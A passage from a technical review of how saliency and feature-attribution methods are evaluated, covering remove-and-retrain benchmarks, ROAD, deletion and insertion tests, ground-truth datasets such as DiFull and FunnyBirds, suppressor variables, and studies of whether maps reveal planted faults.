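Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far accuracy can fall just because the damaged pictures are out-of-distribution. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information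 needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

This effect can make a bad map look good. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features per example,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where z, η and ε are random numbers and the label is whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features carry information about the label. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 other features first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

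### ROAR, the remove-and-retrain benchmark

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), on this result. It works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
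4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A better map results in lower accuracy for the new network. Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on photographs of bird species (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101). The experiment used 18 ways of ranking pixels and required more than 1,000 training runs. It included two trivial comparisons, a random ranking and a simple edge detector called a Sobel filter.

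Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every removal fraction. They were also no better than the edge detector. The three methods work very differently, yet with 90 percent of the pixels removed, their accuracies were within about 5 percentage points of one another on each dataset.

SmoothGrad's averaging did not help. It still lost to the random ranking, and for gradients and Integrated Gradients it was worse than a single map. Two close relatives of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin:

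- SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging: (1/J) Σⱼ gⱼ²
- VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps: (1/J) Σⱼ gⱼ² − ((1/J) Σⱼ gⱼ)²

Suppose one pixel's scores in four noisy copies are 3, −3, 3 and −3, and another's are 1, 1, 1 and 1. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, so it ranks the second pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives 9 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher. Squaring a single map without averaging lifted the three basic methods only slightly above random, so squaring alone explains a small part of the gain. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but they did not establish why.

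One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. A network can guess a missing pixel from the ones around it, so removing scattered pixels destroys little information, and a map that marks a solid region has an advantage even if its ranking is no more accurate. Later results fit this explanation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that Grad-CAM, which produces blurry maps, clearly beat Integrated Gradients. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels selected by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy on the same dataset until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM again did well, and smoothing another method's maps raised that method to about Grad-CAM's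 level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps.

### Retraining tests the data as well as the model

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the network that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, and they also acknowledged that accuracy may not fall if another feature carries the same information as the removed one. Suppose every picture of a ship contains both a hull and water, and the original network uses only the hull. A faithful map marks the hull, but once ROAR removes the hull, the retrained network learns to use the water and the map gets a poor score.

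The dataset with 16 features has a similar problem. The 12 supposedly useless features contain the noise term η, which also contaminates the four useful ones, so a linear model can use the 12 to subtract the noise. If the original model does this, it relies on them, and a faithful map should mark them as important. ROAR correctly shows that the label can be predicted without them, but this doesn't show whether the original model uses them.

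*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms. Under ROAR, a good map should find every feature useful for the task, but ordinary training does not guarantee that a network uses them all.

### The shape of the holes gives away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another source of error, which is that the location of the removed pixels can reveal the answer. For example, if a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, and the test paints over it. The retrained network can then answer perfectly from the position of the paint, so accuracy does not fall and the good map fails the test.

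To find out how much this matters for real pictures, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, which show where the pixels selected by a map are but not their colours. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full pictures.

They describe the leak using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. For the altered picture x′, the class C and the mask M,

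I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered picture. If the holes are plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information leaked by the mask's shape.

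Rong and colleagues therefore fill in the removed pixels so that they are hard to detect. Their procedure, ROAD ("remove and debias"), sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four at its corners. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a network can't recognize the filled pixels as exact averages.

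The new way of filling in removed pixels made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. For example, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the best of four related methods in one ranking and the worst in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61 and that method came first in both.

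Retraining also became almost unnecessary. The correlation between the rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 with a fixed colour to 0.84 in one removal order, and from 0.09 to 0.94 in the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which reduces the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

However, two rankings can agree because they share a bias, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD also favours blurry maps. Cai and colleagues also object to choosing the replacement pixels independently of the saliency method's baseline. An Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline describes each pixel's effect compared with black, while ROAD replaces the pixel with a colour close to the original.

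### Pixels with negative scores

ROAR's most surprising result was that random rankings beat established methods. Cai and colleagues traced much of this result to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes pixels with strongly negative scores last, and these may lie on the object.

Suppose a network chooses between "kite" and "vulture", and both classes start with a raw score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The shape of a wing adds 1 to the score for "kite" and 2 to the score for "vulture". The probability of "kite" becomes e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27, so a map of that probability gives the wing a negative score, even though the wing is evidence of a bird of prey and raised the raw score for "kite". ROAR therefore leaves the wing in the picture. The retrained network learns to recognize kites by it, so its accuracy is high and the saliency method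 scores poorly.

This also fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that squaring the scores helped, since squared scores have no signs.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the old result on three small datasets, where gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal. They then tried ranking pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs. They also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels, removing the rest and retraining, so that a good map leads to high accuracy. To save time and stay closer to the original network, they replaced full retraining with a short adjustment of the last layer using 10 percent of the training images, which was about 100 times faster.

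For ImageNet, they measured accuracy in the short version of both tests and used the area between the two curves as the score. A random ranking would score about 0.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 30.07 | 30.05 |

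Integrated Gradients now clearly beats chance on ResNet-50, but on Swin-T it is almost indistinguishable from a random ranking. Swin-T is a transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them using learned weights called attention. Cai and colleagues suggest that features may cancel along the straight line the method follows. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 at the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off the line, which may be why Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad does well on both networks.

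These results weaken the claim that the basic methods are no better than chance. They give less support to the claim that the new tests rank methods correctly, because Cai and colleagues judged the tests partly by whether Integrated Gradients came first, as theory led them to expect. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, and found little difference between the methods.

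### Different removal tests prefer different maps

Removal tests also give different results from other kinds of test. For example, Binder and colleagues' removal test nearly reversed the ranking from a randomization test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett and colleagues examined whether removal tests at least agree with one another. They used methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires, treating saliency methods as the questionnaires and images as the people who score them. A reliable metric should rank the methods in the same order on every image, and two metrics meant to measure the same thing should give consistent results for the same method.

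*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these checks, says that a metric must be reliable to be valid. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement between metrics, and Rong and colleagues describe it as alarmingly low. A developer who picks a method by its average score under an unreliable metric has little reason to expect it to be the best one for the next image.

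Some of the disagreement comes from how a test removes pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They ran the deletion test with several replacements for the removed patches. One of them, attention masking, does not paint over a patch but stops the transformer from using it at all. Lower scores are better:

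| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients across the layers. When patches were blacked out, no method was clearly better than a random ranking. The value used for black was far outside the range of the scans, so the first few patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were. When patches were removed by attention masking, removing them in random order did much less harm, and all the methods beat the random ranking. The classifier was only 57 percent accurate and the test set had 116 scans, so the order of the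 methods may not carry over to other models. But the difference between the two results shows that the outcome of this kind of test can depend on how the patches are removed.

The choice between deletion and insertion also affects which method scores best. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, compared methods for networks that outline objects in a scene. A form of occlusion, which does nearly the same thing as the deletion test, scored best under deletion, while a gradient method with broader maps scored best under insertion.

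Better replacements would not remove all such conflicts, because some criteria ask different questions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four features. Its output is 20 with all four present, and with only two present it is:

- 7 with features 2 and 3
- 6 with features 3 and 4
- 5 with features 1 and 4
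- 1 with features 1 and 2

Map S scores the four features (2, 4, 3, 1), so its top two are features 2 and 3. Map C scores them (2, 1, 4, 3), so its top two are features 3 and 4.

Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only the top features remain, and a smaller fall is better. The fall is 20 − 7 = 13 for map S and 20 − 6 = 14 for map C, so map S does better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the top features are removed, and a larger fall is better. Removing map S's top features, 2 and 3, leaves 1 and 4, for a fall of 20 − 5 = 15. Removing map C's top features, 3 and 4, leaves 1 and 2, for a fall of 20 − 1 = 19, so map C does better on this measure.

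A third criterion, infidelity, compares each score with the fall in output when that feature alone is removed. In this model those falls are 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with exactly these scores has an infidelity of 0, the best possible value, but it does worse than both S and C on the other two criteria, with a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14.

None of these numbers is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" does not fully specify what an explanation must get right, so evaluators have to choose a criterion based on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Even there, they find that the law and the form of the notice justify only some of the choices in an evaluation. Anyone using a removal score therefore has to justify separately what it is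 meant to measure and how the test alters the input.

### Scores on current vision and language models

Deletion and insertion remain standard tests in 2026, usually without retraining. Schinagl and colleagues tested methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and averaging over black, grey and blurred replacements. The existing methods scored 0.14 to 0.29 on deletion and 0.50 to 0.64 on insertion. Their own method, AHA, is a network they trained to produce maps that score well on both tests. It scored 0.14 on deletion and 0.61 on insertion, which improved to 0.12 and 0.65 after three steps of further adjustment on each test image.

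Training on the test makes the scores harder to interpret. An explainer could learn to pick out pixels whose removal confuses the classifier, whether or not they contain the evidence for its answer. To reduce this risk, Schinagl and colleagues train on whole regions with randomly shifted borders instead of single pixels. They also report gains on tests they did not train on, including ROAD, and concede that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

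*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The methods score tokens, which are image patches and words or pieces of words in the prompt. The test removes or restores tokens and measures the probability the model assigns to its original response. The table gives the range over six benchmarks for ReAGent, the weakest method in most comparisons, and for VTRACE, which the paper introduced.

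| Method and tokens ranked | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent, image only | 0.46–0.54 | 0.41–0.48 |
| VTRACE, image only | 0.56–0.68 | 0.30–0.38 |
| ReAGent, image and text | 0.37–0.38 | 0.32–0.35 |
| VTRACE, image and text | 0.57–0.66 | 0.16–0.21 |

VTRACE scored best on every benchmark, partly because it follows influence through the words of the model's reasoning. In one example, the patch with an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 when Yuan and colleagues counted only its direct effect on the answer, and second when they added up all the indirect paths.

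Neither group's main results include a random ranking or an edge detector, but the gap between insertion and deletion roughly indicates how the methods compare with chance. A random ranking should have a gap near zero, and in the MRI study it did, scoring 0.505 on insertion and 0.512 on deletion with attention masking. On ViT-B/16, the gap was 0.21 for Grad-CAM and 0.47 for AHA. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it was between 0.36 and 0.50 for VTRACE with image and text together, but only 0.03 to 0.05 for ReAGent. If Yuan and colleagues used the same replacement in both tests, ReAGent is barely better than chance and VTRACE is far better. The gap doesn't indicate whether either method would beat a less naive baseline, such as ranking the patches by their distance from the centre of the image.

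Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address the problem of damaged inputs by changing the model instead of the test. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in text in which random words have been replaced by a special mask token. A removal test can use the same token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. A fall in the model's output is then much less likely to come from an unfamiliar input. However, masking the words a saliency map marks as important may create patterns that random masking rarely produces.

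## Tests on data and models with a known correct answer

In a removal test, researchers infer which features mattered from how the network responds. They can avoid some of this guesswork by building the network or its data so that they know at least part of the correct explanation in advance.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and cut the network's connections between them. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone and has its own final classifier, so the class score for the top left photograph cannot depend on the other three. If a map of that score marks any of them, it is certainly wrong. The test is named DiFull, and its result is the share of the positive scores that falls in the right quarter of the grid:

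L = Σ_(p in the right quarter) A⁺(p) / Σ_(all p) A⁺(p)

Here A⁺(p) is the score of pixel p if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform map gets ¼. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, which exposes methods that mark anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

The results on VGG11 and ResNet-18 differed by type of method:

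- Gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were nearly perfect, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero.
- Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the score.
- Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class.
- RISE did poorly. It hides random parts of the picture and gives credit to the pixels that were visible when the output was high, so pixels in the wrong photograph get credit for being visible at the same time as the right ones.

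Grad-CAM's error comes from its averaging step. Suppose one of the layer's grids records fur and has one position per photograph, with the values (1, 0, 0, 1). Only the top left photograph is connected to the class score, so the derivatives are (4, 0, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages them into a weight of 1 and multiplies the whole grid by it, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying position by position would give (4, 0, 0, 0).

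The rules of calculus guarantee the nearly perfect scores for gradients, so those scores are less impressive than they look. Guided backpropagation passes too, although its maps hardly changed in the 2018 randomization tests. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull does not test whether the scores inside the connected photograph are correct. When they left all four photographs connected, the positive scores of the gradient methods were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Nobody knows the correct answer in that case, because the network may really respond to a similar dog in another quarter.

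Some of Grad-CAM's advantage on the connected grid came from explaining only the end of the network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them to the same late layer. In a follow-up on deeper networks, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), LRP did best overall, but its score depended heavily on how much extra weight it gave to positive contributions.

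### Datasets that force a network to use one feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on modified data. They randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. Then they altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or making it brighter. A network that still reaches high accuracy on new pictures must be using the alteration.

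If F is the set of pixels that the alteration affects, the share of the map that falls on them is

Attr%(F) = Σ_(i in F) |φᵢ| / Σ_(all i) |φᵢ|

Zhou and colleagues also measure this share in unaltered pictures, in the area where the watermark would have been, because a network can recognize the negative class by the watermark's absence. They expect a share close to 100 percent in both cases.

They trained 100 networks, 70 percent of which exceeded 95 percent accuracy, and tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on them. No method came consistently close to 100 percent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the picture, where a random map would get 40 percent. The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction. As a network's accuracy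 rose during training, its reliance on the alteration must have risen too, but only SHAP maps of watermarks showed this clearly.

A version with text gave a similar result. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network's accuracy was over 97 percent, but the articles received only 8.6 percent of its attention weights, which some researchers read as importance scores. That was barely more than the articles' 7.9 percent share of the words.

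The random labels make the ground truth credible. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already reported that some methods overstate the importance of certain features. Zhou and colleagues object that the networks in that benchmark could get every answer right using only the background, and so could ignore an object that Yang and Kim expected the maps to highlight.

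### Birds with removable parts

Zhou and colleagues knew which region mattered, but not how much each part of it mattered. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) estimates how much each part matters in computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can redraw a bird without its beak and measure how far the network's score for its species falls. They also put birds with missing parts in the training set, so a bird without a beak is not out-of-distribution.

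For each picture, they add up the map's scores within each part and compare the ranking of the parts with the ranking by actual effect. With ρ for Spearman's rank correlation, the correctness score is

correctness = ½ + ½ × (average ρ)

For example, suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the species score by 8, 5, 2, 1 and 0, and a map swaps the first two but ranks the rest correctly. Then ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9 and the correctness is 0.95. A map with no relation to the true ranking would score about 0.5.

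Five further measures check whether a map marks enough parts, leaves out irrelevant ones and changes suitably when it explains a different species. Hesse and colleagues applied all six to 24 combinations of network and explanation method:

- Integrated Gradients had the best average among the methods that work on any network.
- LIME was about as good at finding the relevant parts but could not rank them meaningfully.
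- Grad-CAM and RISE missed more of the relevant parts, possibly because their maps are too coarse for small parts such as eyes.
- BagNet, a network designed to judge small patches of the picture separately, had the highest score overall.

The methods ranked differently on different networks. Every method was weak on correctness, meaning that the maps tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show which mattered more.

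The ground truth is an approximation, because Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either may change nothing, and both then count as unimportant even though the network uses both. As Hesse and colleagues also note, some of the low correctness may therefore come from summarizing a complicated function with five numbers.

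### A feature that the model uses but that says nothing about the label

DiFull and FunnyBirds define importance by what can change the network's output. Some researchers want ground truth to mean that a feature is informative about the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a definition under which a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. The two definitions conflict in a very simple case, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) works through:

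x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Here s is the signal to be predicted and d is an unrelated disturbance. One can think of two microphones, the first recording a voice and the hum of a fan, and the second recording only the hum. The best predictor subtracts the hum:

ŝ = x₁ − x₂ = s

The model's weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ counts as much as x₁ even though the second microphone alone carries no information about the voice. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable.

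If s = 2 and d = 5, the inputs are (7, 5) and the prediction is 2. The gradient is (1, −1). Gradient times input gives (7, −5), and so do Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP if zero stands for a missing feature. These scores are reasonable if "important" means "used by the model", because setting x₂ to zero would change the prediction from 2 to 7. But if it means "informative about the label", x₂ should get 0 and all these methods are wrong.

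*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) takes the second view. It cites a proof that gradient-based scores and LRP reduce to the weight vector in a linear model, so these methods cannot avoid assigning importance to suppressor variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested methods against the same definition on artificial linear data and found that many popular ones did poorly.

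The first definition is the right one for judging whether a map is faithful. A map that gave x₂ a score of 0 would hide the fact that the predictor fails when the second microphone breaks. But the critics have identified a danger for anyone who uses maps to look for spurious features. A high score on a watermark may mean that the network uses the watermark as evidence for the class, or that it subtracts the watermark to recover the image of the animal underneath, and the map looks the same in both cases. The developer can tell them apart by checking whether the watermark is more common in one class of the training data.

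Suppressors also make Zhou and colleagues' target of 100 percent look somewhat strict. A network may detect an unusually bright region by comparing it with its surroundings, and a faithful map would then assign some of the credit to the surroundings.

### Conspicuous features get high scores anyway

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how much a saliency map depends on what the network has learned about a watermark. They trained networks to distinguish dogs from cats using three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did.

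The table shows how well the networks did on new pictures. The numbers are the probability that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, so 0.5 is chance.

| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark as evidence of a dog, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated the class, but those in the second row did not use it this way. If saliency maps showed what a network uses as evidence, the watermark should stand out far more in the first group's maps than in the second's.

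Clark and colleagues divided the average unsigned score in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. For all five methods they tested, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whatever the training. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variance in the ratio, while its distribution in the training data (mostly on dogs or equally common in both classes) explained only 2 to 3 percent. An edge detector also responded strongly to the watermark.

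Another experiment used networks trained on pictures in which low numbers stood for bright colours and high numbers for dark ones. The pictures contained the same information, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for one version of LRP and for Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. It also lowered the ratio for Integrated Gradients in networks trained with watermarks. This is expected from the formulas, because a method that multiplies by the input gives little credit to a pixel whose value is near zero.

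These results are strong evidence that a map marking a watermark doesn't prove the network relies on it. They are weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. The performance of the networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the test images of dogs had one, so the watermark affected their output and a faithful map should have marked it to some extent. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of network and ignored the signs of the scores. But the networks trained with balanced watermarks performed about equally well with and without them, and their maps still marked the watermark almost as strongly as the maps of networks that had learned to rely on it.

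The finding also affects how to interpret tests with planted faults. If the fault is visually prominent, a saliency method may appear to detect it when it is only highlighting a bright area.

### Four kinds of planted fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the weights and the test inputs, and checked whether saliency maps revealed them. Most of their experiments used a small network that distinguishes birds from dogs.

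For the first fault, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could classify empty pictures of sky and bamboo with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. The maps did highlight them. The researchers compared the maps with two versions of the correct answer using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomization tests. The first version gives all the importance to the background. Most of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, while random noise scored almost zero. The second version also weights the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, and the scores against it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

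The second version is partly circular, because each method helps determine the answers it is scored against. The choice of version greatly affects VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which had the two lowest scores under the first (0.08 and 0.06) and the two highest under the second (0.98 and 0.89). Zhou and colleagues raise another objection. A network they trained on the same data could reach high accuracy from either the animals alone or the backgrounds alone, so a faithful map might mark both.

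For the second fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the training labels. They then compared the maps of a mislabelled picture with the maps of the same picture from a network trained on its correct label. The SSIM between them was 0.73 to 0.99 for all methods, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the error from the maps. The maps may still be correct, because a network that has memorized the label "bird" for a picture of a dog may use the dog's pixels to produce that label.

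"Debugging Tests for Model Explanations" repeated the 2018 cascading randomization test from "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" on VGG-16 to imitate a software error that resets part of a network. Guided backpropagation again gave nearly the same maps when the upper layers were random, and so did several other methods that change the backward pass, including some versions of LRP. The later objections to cascading randomization also apply to this test.

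The last fault was an out-of-distribution input. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. They compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. Gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70 with the clothing network's maps, but the pixel rank correlation was about zero. To a viewer, the maps still looked like reasonable explanations of a shirt or a shoe.

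### Whether testers noticed the faults

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the breeds that a network predicted, and maps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they would be to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for three of the networks:

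| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the network with reset weights and the one shown unfamiliar breeds. For these two faults and the wrong labels, they mostly cited the predictions rather than the maps as their reason, since they could see that the predicted breed was wrong.

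The spurious backgrounds were the hardest case to judge. Most participants said the maps did not highlight what they expected, and the median rating fell by two points for gradients and SmoothGrad, but the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended the network. All participants saw maps, so the study cannot show how the ratings would have differed without them. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people might rely more on maps in a task where they can't recognize a wrong answer themselves.

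Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that some of these faults can be detected without an explanation method. For example, resetting a network's weights makes its predictions wrong, which an ordinary accuracy check would catch. Saliency maps would be more valuable for a network that gives right answers for the wrong reasons.

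They also object that experimenters often show people only the examples that contain the fault. To illustrate, they removed all negative reviews with the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. A network trained on the rest was no better than chance on test sentences containing the word, but fewer than 3.3 percent of the test sentences contained it. Someone who inspected ten random sentences would have at most about a 29 percent chance of seeing any that did.

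### Faults that the user does not know about

A second study by Adebayo's group, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), considered a developer who doesn't know which spurious feature to look for. The researchers tied a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to a single class in hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays or pictures of dog breeds.

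They checked that the networks had learned the fault by adding the spurious feature to images from other classes. If more than 85 percent of the predictions switched to the class tied to that feature, they counted the network as faulty. In a normal network, fewer than 10 percent switched. This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it shows directly that the feature controls the output.

The table gives the SSIM values for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The "correct map" marks only the tag.

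| Comparison | Good result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged X-ray, with the correct map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of an untagged X-ray | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of a tagged X-ray | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
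| Normal network's map of a tagged X-ray, with a map of only the tag | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row suggests that the maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag if the developer already has a tagged X-ray. The last row shows false alarms, since the normal network's maps also marked the tag. On dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps came closer to marking only the tag (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the best score in the first row and the worst in the other three, as expected of a method that marks conspicuous shapes in any network.

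The second row represents the situation of a developer who has only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer to the fault. On their scale, however, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so three of the four methods did give noticeably different maps for the two networks, which complicates the conclusion. But a developer usually has one network and no normal copy to compare it with, and a difference between two maps does not show which network is faulty. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault even when the researchers knew about it.

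They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance which spurious features might be present. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions, which rank the training examples that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The median recommendations for the faulty network, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

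| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who used TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the network. TCAV has an advantage here because a user who suspects a hospital tag can test for it directly.

### Information that people cannot see in the maps

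Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information about unknown faults than the 2022 study suggests. They first examined its similarity scores using artificial maps. An ideal method marked the fault perfectly, and another produced only noise. The scores were almost the same:

| Artificial method | Match with the correct map | Faulty and normal networks, no fault in the picture | Faulty and normal networks, fault in the picture | EDS |
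|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.82 |
| Random noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.51 |

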